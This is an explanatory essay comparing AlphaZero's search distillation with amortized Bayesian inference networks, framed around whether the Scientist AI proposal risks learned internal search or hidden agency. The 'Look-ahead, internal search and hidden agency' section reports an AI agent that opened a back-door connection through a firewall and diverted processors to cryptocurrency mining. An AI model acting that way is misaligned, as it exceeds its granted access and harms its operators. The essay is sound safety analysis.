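# Distilling game search and amortizing Bayesian posteriors: where the comparison breaks down

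## What are game-search distillation and amortized inference, and why compare them?

Game-search distillation and amortized inference both train a neural network to give, in a fraction of a second, an answer that would otherwise take a long calculation. In game-search distillation, the calculation is a search through possible continuations of a game, and the network learns to output directly the move preferences that the search produces. In amortized inference, the calculation uses probabilities to weigh hypotheses against evidence, and the network learns to return approximately the same probabilities in one forward pass (a single run from input to output).

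Game-search distillation produced AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go in 2017. Statisticians use amortized inference when they have to solve thousands of similar problems, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed using it to build a powerful AI system without goals of its own. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks have found that a chess network trained on the results of search computes some of its moves from representations of later moves. How far this finding applies to networks trained on probabilities depends on how similar the two kinds of training are.

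### Networks that copy a search

A program like AlphaZero relies on a policy network, which maps a position to a probability for each legal move, and a value network, which maps the position to a forecast of the game's result. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) combined the two into a single network for AlphaZero. Its forecast ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

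Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these outputs to simulate lines of play from the current position. At each step it favors moves that the policy network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that it has not yet tried often. When a line reaches the edge of what has been explored, the search adds the value network's forecast to the running average of every move along the line. The next simulation starts again from the current position. After a few hundred simulations, the better moves have received most of the visits. The search then outputs each move's share of the visits, so a move that 300 of 400 simulations went through gets 75%.

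AlphaZero plays games against itself in this way and trains its network's policy output to match the visit counts and its value output to match the final result. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains, the visit counts are available as soon as the search for a move ends, while the result is available only when the game is over. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search produces better training data. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). After training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program at the time, without losing any. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

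AlphaZero still searches when it plays, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the search its network has learned to replace. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero with and without search. On 10,000 chess puzzles, each counted as solved only if the program found every move, AlphaZero solved 56.1% using only its policy output and 95.6% with 400 simulations per move. Much of its strength therefore still depended on search. In a tournament, the version with search was rated about 700 Elo points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 98% against the version without it.

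The same team also tried distillation without self-play. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a move, spending 50 milliseconds on each, or about 8,864 days of engine time in total. A transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 270 million parameters learned to predict those estimates. By evaluating each legal move once and playing the best, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. It was still clearly weaker than the Stockfish setting that produced its training data.

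### Networks that copy a probability calculation

The probability calculation goes back to Bayes' rule, and a visit to the doctor is enough to show its parts. A patient has a sore throat. Suppose that there are only two possible causes, a bacterial infection and a virus, and that one in ten such patients has the bacterial infection. That one in ten is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The doctor takes a swab, and the test is positive. Such tests come out positive in 90% of patients with the bacterium and in 5% of the others. These two figures are likelihoods: each is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them:

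$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis, $d$ is the evidence, and $P(d)$ is the total probability of the evidence across all hypotheses. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have the bacterium, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 900, 45 test positive. So 90 of the 135 positive results come from infected patients, and a positive result raises the probability of infection from one in ten to two in three. Two in three is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after updating on the evidence with Bayes' rule.

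The doctor often cares more about what will happen next than about the cause. Suppose the fever goes within two days in 80% of bacterial cases treated with antibiotics, and goes on its own in that time in 30% of viral cases. With antibiotics, this patient's chance of losing the fever within two days is then two-thirds of 80% plus one-third of 30%, or about 63%. The doctor can make this forecast without settling on a diagnosis. It is called a posterior predictive, the probability of a further observation averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their posterior probabilities.

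With two hypotheses, this calculation is quick. The difficulty is $P(d)$, which requires a sum over every way the evidence could have come about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with wet grass. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains is easy, but estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet is much harder, because snow, sleet or an unmentioned sprinkler could also be responsible, alone or in combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The traditional solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move through the space of hypotheses and visit each one roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC has good theoretical guarantees, but it starts from scratch with every new dataset, as *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026),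 a study of models of decision-making, points out.

Amortized inference replaces the repeated calculation with a trained network. In the sore throat example, a programmer would simulate a million patients, drawing a cause for each from the prior and then a test result from the likelihood. The network receives only the test result and assigns a probability to each possible cause. Training rewards it according to the probability it gave the cause that was drawn. No set of answers scores better on average than the true posterior, so training pushes the network towards the posterior without anyone having to compute it. *ALINE* (2025), a method for deciding which data to collect next, calls this kind of network an inference network and trains it to approximate either the posterior or the posterior predictive.

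Two amortized inference methods come up often in the literature. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is trained on many datasets simulated from a prior. It takes a whole dataset as input and returns a posterior predictive distribution. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object, such as a causal diagram, step by step, and learns to produce each possible object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the GFlowNet samples from the posterior.

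### What the two have in common

The word amortization comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large cost over time. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces its use in computation to statisticians working on inference, and notes that researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) had developed the same practice without the name. Amos's definition covers both practices: a network learns to map each context directly to the solution of its optimization problem, across a family of related problems. In a game, the context is a position and the solution is a good move. In inference, the context is the data and the solution is the distribution closest to the true posterior among those the network can express.

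Amortization can save a great deal of time. In one of Amos's examples, a network that encodes images of handwritten digits took 0.4 milliseconds to produce solutions as good as those an optimizer starting from scratch found in about 8 seconds. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes the same trade-off in statistics, where heavy computation during training makes it possible to approximate posteriors for new datasets with almost no further computation. Ruoss and colleagues made this trade-off in chess when they used 24 years of engine time to label positions, and they used the phrase "amortized planning" in their title.

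An amortized network is reliable only for problems like those it was trained on, whereas an MCMC program can work on a new statistical model as soon as someone writes it down, and a search program can work on any legal position. Shreshtth and colleagues warn that the network's accuracy and stability fall when the process that generated the data differs from the simulated one. *Divide-and-Conquer* adds that such networks learn incidental features of the training setup, such as the size of the datasets.

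Most amortized networks are what Amos calls fully amortized, meaning that after training they no longer have access to the quantity that the original calculation optimized. For example, a policy network cannot try out a move on a board, and an inference network cannot look up a likelihood. Any part of the calculation that is still needed has to happen inside the network, using whatever mechanisms it learned in training.

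### The Scientist AI and its comparison with Go

The question matters in practice because of the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the observed data and assigns each a probability. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a candidate answer to a question is right. In the vocabulary above, the world model approximates a posterior over theories and the inference machine approximates a posterior predictive. The inference machine is a neural network, and much of its training data would come from simulations generated by the world model. Later publications from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the idea, rename the parts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,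 2026) uses the names Predictor and Explainer.

In the original proposal, Bengio and colleagues use Go to illustrate their claim that describing how a world works can be far simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code and are the complete world model. Optimal play, which follows from the rules by calculation alone, is exact inference in their terms, but no computer can carry it out. Strong play is therefore approximate inference, and it takes a large network such as that of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner. They argue that a program trained on human games can at best learn to play like the best humans, while AlphaGo surpassed them by learning from games it had generated with the rules. The inference machine is to learn from the world model's simulations in the same way.

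The two approaches also resemble each other after training. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could refine its first answer with extra computation at run time, "along lines similar to Monte-Carlo Tree Search in AlphaGo". It would generate short explanations that make the probability estimate more accurate, as a good argument can settle a doubtful question. The 2026 design keeps this division between a quick direct answer and a slower one that averages over several sampled explanations.

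The comparison so far is about computation. In both cases, a large network approximates an intractable calculation based on a small model of the world. This does not imply that an inference machine would plan as a chess program does. The proposal in fact contrasts games and inference on goals. A chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, keeps this contrast. These researchers therefore use the game network both as a model for their inference machine and as an example of what it must not become. They also describe a chess network that proposes a move instantly as performing "a form of implicit planning", which raises the question of what an inference network might be doing implicitly.

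### The worry

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the concepts AI safety researchers usually use to describe the danger. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. By this definition, something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, for example, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches for weights that produce good outputs. Most of the networks it finds may have only useful habits and do no searching, but it could also find a network that runs a search of its own, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

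Training a network on the results of a game search favours any internal mechanism that reproduces those results, and one such mechanism is a search. A posterior is also the result of a long calculation over many alternatives, so training on posteriors might favour a mechanism that generates hypotheses and selects the promising ones. Its standard for what counts as promising would be whatever worked during training, not something a programmer wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with a maze in which every door is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors may have learned to reach red things, and nobody will notice until it encounters a blue door. The corresponding fear for an inference network is that its standard drifts from how well a hypothesis fits the evidence to whether the network's answer would help bring about some outcome in the outside world.

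That argument depends on several conjectures, any of which could be false. A network may reproduce the results of a search by pattern recognition, without searching. A mechanism that sifts hypotheses may select them only by fit to the data, in which case it is an optimizer but doesn't optimize for any outcome in the world. LawZero's safety case addresses the last conjecture through consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a network for the effects of its deployed outputs.

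### Look-ahead, internal search and hidden agency

Discussions of the worry tend to slide between three properties that a network can have separately.

Look-ahead means computing a present output from internal representations of later steps, whether or not the network compares alternatives. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a chess puzzle that illustrates this. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A network looks ahead if it chooses the knight move partly because it has internally represented the rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues state that they studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

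Internal search requires more, because the network must generate several candidates, evaluate them and use those evaluations to choose among them. In the same puzzle, it would have to work out the consequences of the knight sacrifice and of, say, a quiet queen move, rate the two outcomes and choose a move based on the ratings. Some networks are designed to do this. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, which has a built-in tree search over its own internal representations of future states. They think a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure without having it built in.

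Hidden agency, which LawZero calls implicit agency, is goal-directed behaviour of a trained network that its designers did not specify. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* gives an example from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose researchers reported in a December 2025 preprint that one of their AI agents had done two things nobody designed it to do. It had opened a connection to an outside address, in effect a back door through the company's firewall, and had diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. This behaviour doesn't show what computation inside the agent produced it. The agent also had access to real computers, unlike an inference network that only returns probabilities.

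Look-ahead does not guarantee internal search, and internal search does not guarantee hidden agency. The chess network may follow one line of play to its end without comparing it with others. A network that searches internally for the best chess move pursues only what its designers trained it to pursue, and a network that searches for the hypothesis that best fits the data need not have any goal concerning the world. Hidden agency also does not clearly depend on internal search, since an agent could head for red objects out of habit, without a plan. Hubinger and colleagues base their account on search but concede in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. Evidence of look-ahead in a chess network is therefore two uncertain steps away from hidden agency, and the move from games to inference adds another.

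## What is each network trained to copy?

The size of that last step depends on each network's training data. AlphaZero's network learns from searches it helped guide and games it helped play, while an inference network learns from examples that a simulator draws at random, regardless of the network's output.

### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero's network learns to predict the visit counts and game results produced by self-play with search, and the improved network then guides the next searches. In chess, Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move, which took about 40 milliseconds, and the program played 44 million games in nine hours.

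Each simulation walks down a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For every move $a$ in a position $s$, the tree stores the number of earlier simulations that took the move, $N(s,a)$, the average value of the positions they led to, $Q(s,a)$, and the probability that the policy network gave the move, $P(s,a)$. Researchers call $P$ a prior too, but it measures how promising a move looks before any search, not how probable a hypothesis is. In each position, the simulation takes the move with the highest total of

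$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where the sum runs over all the moves in that position and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. This is the rule that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero took its search. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so early simulations mostly follow the network and later ones mostly follow $Q$.

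Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $c$ be 1. After 100 simulations, the moves have 70, 20 and 10 visits and average values of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The bonuses are then 0.07, 0.14 and 0.18, and the totals are 0.27, 0.29 and 0.23, so the next simulation tries B, although A has the highest average value so far. If B leads to bad positions, its average falls and the simulations go back to A.

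Suppose that by the end of the search, 600 of the 800 simulations have gone through A, 150 through B and 50 through C. Dividing by 800 gives the target for the policy network: 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The search has shifted probability from B and C to A, and training shifts the network's own probabilities in the same direction. It does so by reducing this loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

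$$l = (z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_a$ is a move's share of the visits, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave that move, $z$ is the result of the game, and $v$ is the network's forecast of that result. The last term only keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. It is 0.85 (using natural logarithms) with the network's original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its minimum is 0.70. The minimum is above zero because the visits are spread over three moves.

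The value output $v$ is trained to predict the game's final result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1 from the viewpoint of the player to move, rather than the search's estimate of the position. The squared error $(z-v)^2$ is lowest on average when $v$ equals the mean result. If the player to move wins 70% of the games that pass through similar positions and loses the other 30%, the best forecast is 0.4. The search affects this mean only indirectly, through the moves it chooses for both sides.

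After training reduces the loss, the updated network guides the next search. If it now gives A a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the next search of a similar position sends more of its early simulations through A and can use the rest to explore positions further down that line. Better value forecasts also help by making the averages in $Q$ more accurate. The same 800 simulations therefore produce a better target.

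Leela Chess Zero, whose network Jenner and colleagues examined for look-ahead, trains the same way. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the network's policy output learns by cross-entropy against the search's normalized visit counts, and its value output learns from the final game results. The evidence of look-ahead therefore comes from a network trained to imitate a search.

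### Expert iteration and the gap that remains

Two groups published this loop in 2017. In May, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The expert is a tree search, which finds strong moves slowly, and the apprentice is a network that learns to imitate them. In October, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which it described as "its own teacher". In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) counts a third independent discovery, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and uses his terms for the loop's two halves. Amplification runs the network many times inside a search to get a better answer than it gives alone, and distillation trains the network to give that better answer directly.

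*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search finds strong actions from a single position but learns nothing that carries over to other positions, while a network can generalize across positions but needs something better than itself to imitate. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* considers two targets for the network, the move the search selected and the whole distribution of visits. In the example above, using only the selected move would give a target of 1, 0 and 0, which discards the fact that B received 150 simulations and C only 50. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the method outside board games, and also uses the visit counts at the root of the tree as the improved policy.

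The AlphaGo Zero experiments show how much of a search a network can learn from this training. Silver and colleagues trained the program for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, then tested it in a tournament with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four, so at a gap of 2,130 points the raw network would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

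The raw network was nevertheless strong. Using a single pass and no search, it came close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had used a full search to beat the European champion in 2015. Ord attributes the remaining gap between the network and the search to a plateau in training, when the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of what the search would do.

### Training an inference network

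An inference network learns from a simulator, without an opponent or search. As in the sore throat example, the simulator draws a hypothesis $h$ and then data $d$, and the network gives each hypothesis a probability $q(h \mid d)$ from the data alone. Its loss is $-\log q(h \mid d)$ for the hypothesis that the simulator drew, so the loss is large when the network gave that hypothesis a low probability.

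A few lines of algebra show why this loss leads to the posterior. Take all the simulated pairs that contain the same data $d$. Among them, each hypothesis turns up with frequency $P(h \mid d)$, since the simulator drew the pairs from the prior and the likelihood. The average loss on these pairs is therefore

$$-\sum_h P(h \mid d)\log q(h \mid d) \;=\; -\sum_h P(h \mid d)\log P(h \mid d) \;+\; \sum_h P(h \mid d)\log\frac{P(h \mid d)}{q(h \mid d)}$$

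The first sum on the right does not contain $q$, so the network cannot change it. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\log x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid d)\log\frac{q(h \mid d)}{P(h \mid d)} \;\le\; \sum_h \bigl(q(h \mid d)-P(h \mid d)\bigr) \;\le\; 0$$

The divergence is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if $q(h \mid d)=P(h \mid d)$ for every hypothesis. The posterior is therefore the only distribution that minimizes the loss. The derivation holds for any data the simulator can produce.

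Prior-data fitted networks use the same principle with a different label. The programmer simulates a whole dataset, hides one outcome, and trains the network by cross-entropy to predict it from the rest. With the hidden outcome in place of $h$ and the visible data in place of $d$, the same algebra shows that the best answer is the posterior predictive. The hypothesis that generated each dataset never appears in the loss. The network learns to average over hypotheses because different hypotheses can generate datasets whose visible parts look alike.

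*α-PFN* (2026), which uses such networks to choose the next experiment, reports that they train on millions of simulated datasets, typically for about a day on one graphics processor. The weights stay fixed after training.

For example, suppose a coin is fair with prior probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it is biased and lands heads 90% of the time. The simulator picks a coin, tosses it three times and shows the network only the first two tosses. In 10,000 rounds, it picks about 8,000 fair coins, of which 2,000 start with two heads, and 2,000 biased coins, of which 1,620 start with two heads. Of these 3,620 rounds, 1,620 involve the biased coin, so the posterior probability that the coin is biased is 0.45. The third toss is heads in 1,000 of the fair rounds and 1,458 of the biased ones, so the probability of heads on that toss is 2,458 out of 3,620, or 0.68.

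The training examples show two heads followed by either heads or tails, and never include the number 0.68. Each example moves the network's forecast up or down, and these changes balance at 0.68, where the average loss is 0.63. The average loss is 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5, which would be right if the coin were certainly fair, and 0.81 for a forecast of 0.9, which would be right if it were certainly biased.

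Training pushes an inference network towards the mathematical optimum, but real networks fall short of it, much as AlphaGo Zero's raw network fell short of its search. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) compares three methods that estimate posteriors from 10,000 simulated pairs. It measures how accurately a trained classifier can tell each method's samples from those of a reference posterior, so 50% would mean a perfect imitation. Taking the best method for each problem, the median accuracy was 58% on ten standard problems and 86% on three problems involving time series. The methods built on a prior-data fitted network often recovered the range of each unknown quantity taken separately but had trouble with how the quantities vary together.

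Instead of simulated pairs, the network may use draws from a sampler such as MCMC as its labels. It may also learn from an unnormalized score, as a GFlowNet can from the prior times the likelihood.

### The same loss with different targets

The two kinds of training are most alike in the loss itself. AlphaZero's policy loss and the loss of an inference network can be the same line of code,

$$-\sum_i t_i \log q_i$$

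where $q_i$ is the probability that the network gives to option $i$ and $t_i$ is the target. In AlphaZero the options are moves and the targets are shares of visits. In an inference network the options are hypotheses, and the target is 1 for the hypothesis that the simulator drew and 0 for the rest. Averaged over many draws, those ones and zeros become the posterior.

The corrections to the network also have the same form. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each option, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the score is $q_i - t_i$. If three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and an inference network currently outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, training pushes the first hypothesis's score up and the other two down by the same amounts as for moves A, B and C in the chess example.

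For comparison, AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained a network with the same architecture to copy human experts instead of the search. They kept the loss but gave the value term less weight, and they replaced the visit shares with a target of 1 for the move the human had played. This network predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But within the first day, the self-taught program, playing with search, had overtaken the player trained on human moves.

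AlphaZero's value output is in one respect closer to an inference network than its policy output is. It learns an average from single game results, as the coin network does from single tosses. We therefore can't tell from the loss function whether a network is learning to plan or to estimate, and training with cross-entropy is not evidence that a network only predicts. The loss also doesn't determine which mechanism the network learns. Sandmann and colleagues note that Leela's look-ahead and the preference for safe moves that sometimes overrides it emerged from the same training objective.

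### Where the training signals differ

The loss doesn't distinguish the two networks, so the difference must lie in where their targets come from. AlphaZero's policy target changes as the network improves, because a better network guides the search differently. The position that gave 600, 150 and 50 visits today may give 700, 60 and 40 next week. The coin network's target after two heads stays at 0.68 throughout training.

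Moving targets come from self-play, however, and a game network can be trained without it. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on evaluations from Stockfish, which did not change while the network learned. Conversely, some inference networks have targets that depend on another network. *α-PFN* trains one network to make predictions, then uses its outputs as targets for a second. The first network is fixed by then, so the targets don't change, but the second network inherits any errors in them.

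The Scientist AI is more like AlphaZero in this respect than the coin example suggests. Its world model weighs theories by how well they explain the data. Bengio and colleagues expect that calculating this fit exactly will often be intractable, and suggest that the inference machine could estimate it. Since the world model's simulations also train the inference machine, each part would then help train the other. The training targets would therefore change as the parts improved, even though the exact posterior stays the same. One effect Bengio and colleagues foresee is that theories requiring a lot of computation would receive too little probability.

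AlphaZero's network also affects which positions it learns from. If it gives a move almost no probability, the search seldom tries that move, so the program seldom plays it and the positions that follow rarely appear in the training data. AlphaGo Zero's developers countered this by mixing random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the move probabilities at the root of each search. The training data still changed as the player changed. After three hours of training, the program played greedily to capture stones, as a beginner would, and after 70 hours its self-play games contained several battles at once.

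A coin simulator, by contrast, draws the next coin independently of the network's last answer. Some training methods for inference networks give up this independence. Bengio and colleagues mention that GFlowNet training can concentrate on cases where the current approximation is poor, so the network's errors influence which cases it trains on. This changes how often each case appears in training but not its correct answer. In AlphaZero, a change in play can also change the correct answer, because the average result from a position depends on how well both sides play afterwards.

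For an inference network, the prior and the likelihood determine a single correct probability for every possible input before training begins. AlphaZero's policy target depends on the number of simulations, the exploration constant, the noise and the current weights, as well as the rules of the game. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from each position, but they don't always determine a single best move. If two moves both force checkmate, any split of probability between them is equally good play.

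The inference network's target is not always unique either. Bengio and colleagues point out that a conditional probability is undefined when the evidence has probability zero. Suppose someone tells the coin network that the coin landed on its edge, which neither hypothesis allows. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues consider this a potential weakness, because a hidden process could use it to steer the output, and they propose not giving the system inconsistent questions.

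Evidence that is merely rare causes a similar problem in practice. In the coin example, the posterior after twenty tails in a row is well defined and overwhelmingly favours the fair coin. But this sequence would appear less than once on average in a million simulated sequences of 20 tosses, so training would do little to correct a wrong answer to it. The network would have to get it right by generalizing from other sequences. Even a unique correct answer doesn't determine how the network computes it, because many different sets of weights could produce exactly the right outputs.

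Finally, AlphaZero's training depends on who wins each game, and the coin example has no equivalent. The result $z$ appears directly in the value loss. It also affects the policy target indirectly, because the value forecasts feed into $Q$ and the selection rule sends more simulations to moves with a high $Q$. AlphaGo Zero also used game results as a signal outside the loss. A newly trained network began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this contest and always used the latest weights. LawZero's consequence-invariant training would rule out both kinds of signal where they depend on the effects of a network's deployed outputs.

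Including game results in the loss function does not by itself make training favour winning. If a programmer reversed the sign of every result, a network that only forecast the outcomes of a fixed collection of games would make the same forecasts with the sign reversed, just as the coin network would give the same probabilities with the names swapped if someone relabelled heads as tails. If the scores inside its search were reversed too, AlphaZero would learn to lose, because its search uses the forecasts to choose moves.

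## How does picking a best move differ from weighing hypotheses?

A game search works back from the ends of the lines of play by taking maximums and minimums, because each player picks the move that is best for them. A posterior calculation multiplies and adds probabilities without selecting a single hypothesis.

### The two recursions

Conventional chess programs compute the minimax value of a position. If $s_a$ is the position that follows from $s$ after the move $a$, the value is

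$$V(s)=\begin{cases}u(s) & \text{at the end of a line}\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the player is to move}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here $u(s)$ is the player's score, or an estimate of it if the program stops searching before the game ends. A position has the value of its best continuation for the player when the player is to move, and of its worst when the opponent is to move.

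Hypotheses can form a tree too. An illness may come in several strains, and each strain may produce a positive test with a different probability. Let $L(n)$ be the probability of the evidence $d$ under a hypothesis $n$, and let $c$ run over the more specific versions of $n$:

$$L(n)=\begin{cases}P(d\mid n) & \text{if } n \text{ is fully specific}\\ \sum_c P(c\mid n)\,L(c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

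At the root, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood $L$ and dividing by the sum of these products gives the posterior. Game search and Bayesian inference both work from the leaves to the root, but they differ in how a node combines its branches.

### One tree, worked both ways

Suppose a tree has two branches. Branch A has leaves of 0.9 and 0.3, and both leaves of branch B are 0.5. If A and B are moves, each leaf is the player's chance of winning after one of the opponent's replies. If the opponent picks the reply that is worse for the player, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.5, so the player should choose B. If a coin toss decides the reply, A is worth 0.6 on average, so the player should choose A.

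Now suppose A and B are two equally common illnesses, each with two equally common strains, and the leaves are the probabilities of a positive test. A positive result has probability 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, so if a patient tests positive, the posterior is 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%, for A and 45.5% for B. The calculation doesn't choose between the two. To pick a treatment, a doctor also needs to know how bad each mistake would be, which the posterior doesn't include.

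The random replies and the illnesses give the same averages, 0.6 and 0.5. The maximum at the root makes the game a decision. *Revisiting Algebra and Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Ravanbakhsh and Greiner, 2014) treats all these calculations as one family, defining inference broadly enough to include any sequence of sums, minimums and maximums over a set of variables. One of its examples takes a minimum over an adversary's variables, a sum over chance variables and a maximum over the variables someone controls. In this broad sense, Bengio and colleagues can fairly call optimal play in Go exact inference. However, the posterior predictive they want from their inference machine contains only sums and products.

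Ravanbakhsh and Greiner also point out that minimum and maximum are choice functions, which always return one of their inputs. In the example, no leaf has the value 0.6, but one does have the minimax value, 0.5, and a program can report the line of play that leads to it.

### AlphaZero averages too

The contrast is weaker for AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues explain that its search averages the evaluations in a subtree instead of computing their minimax value. Its $Q$ values are therefore weighted sums, like the probabilities of a positive test.

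In AlphaZero, however, the weights are visit counts, which favour moves that are good for whoever is moving. In branch A, the simulations would try both replies a few times and then mostly follow the one that leaves the player with 0.3. If 95 of 100 visits go there, the average is 0.33, close to the minimum. The two strains of illness A, by contrast, keep their weights of one half each, whatever the probabilities in the leaves. So finding an average inside a program does not show that the program is weighing hypotheses, because one also has to know whether the values influence the weights.

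Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because errors in a network's evaluations tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root. For example, if ten moves are equally good, taking the maximum selects the one the network overrates most.

### What each calculation can skip

Taking maximums and minimums lets a program skip most of the tree. Suppose it has worked out that B is worth 0.5 and then finds the 0.3 leaf under A. The opponent can hold A to 0.3 or less, so the program can reject A without examining the other reply, even if a million positions follow from it. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, always leads to the same move as the full calculation.

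Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, describe how much it can save. If every position has $w$ moves and the program looks $d$ moves ahead, the full tree has $w^d$ leaves. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had shown that a program must still examine at least

$$w^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+w^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up and down. With 35 moves per position, roughly the average in chess, and a depth of nine, this reduces 79 trillion leaves to 54 million.

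The saving depends on trying good moves first. A program that looked at A's 0.9 leaf before the 0.3 leaf would have to examine both. Plaat and colleagues tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. Among the deeply searched positions where pruning occurred, the first move tried was enough to end the search there more than 90% of the time. Earlier reports put several chess programs within a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 of the minimum.

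A sum has no equivalent shortcut. Suppose the doctor doesn't know how often the strain with the 0.9 leaf tests positive. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the posterior probability of A could be anywhere from 23% to 57%. An upper limit on the missing terms limits the error, but the exact answer depends on all of them.

Many small terms can also add up to more than one large term. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But about $10^{28}$ sequences have 60 heads, and only one has 100. A forecast based only on the most probable sequence would therefore be 100 heads, although the number falls between 55 and 65 about three-quarters of the time. Samplers such as MCMC do skip most hypotheses, but this introduces random error, whereas alpha–beta pruning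 loses no accuracy.

A network may need to represent less to pick a best move than to weigh hypotheses. In the chess puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, one forced line determines the right move, so a network can find the move by representing only that line. Representing a single hypothesis is enough to approximate a posterior only when that hypothesis has nearly all the probability.

### What an opponent adds

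The minimum in the recursion stands for an opponent whose reply depends on the player's move. In the same puzzle, the black pawn captures on g6 because White has just put a knight there. Evidence doesn't depend on which hypothesis is being considered, so the patient's test stays positive whichever illness the doctor has in mind. The doctor has one result to explain, while the player needs an answer to every reply the opponent could make.

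Logicians express the same difference with the phrases "there is" and "for every". The evidence has an explanation if there are values for all the unknowns that fit the evidence. A player has a winning strategy if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) uses formulas that alternate these phrases as a model of a two-player game.

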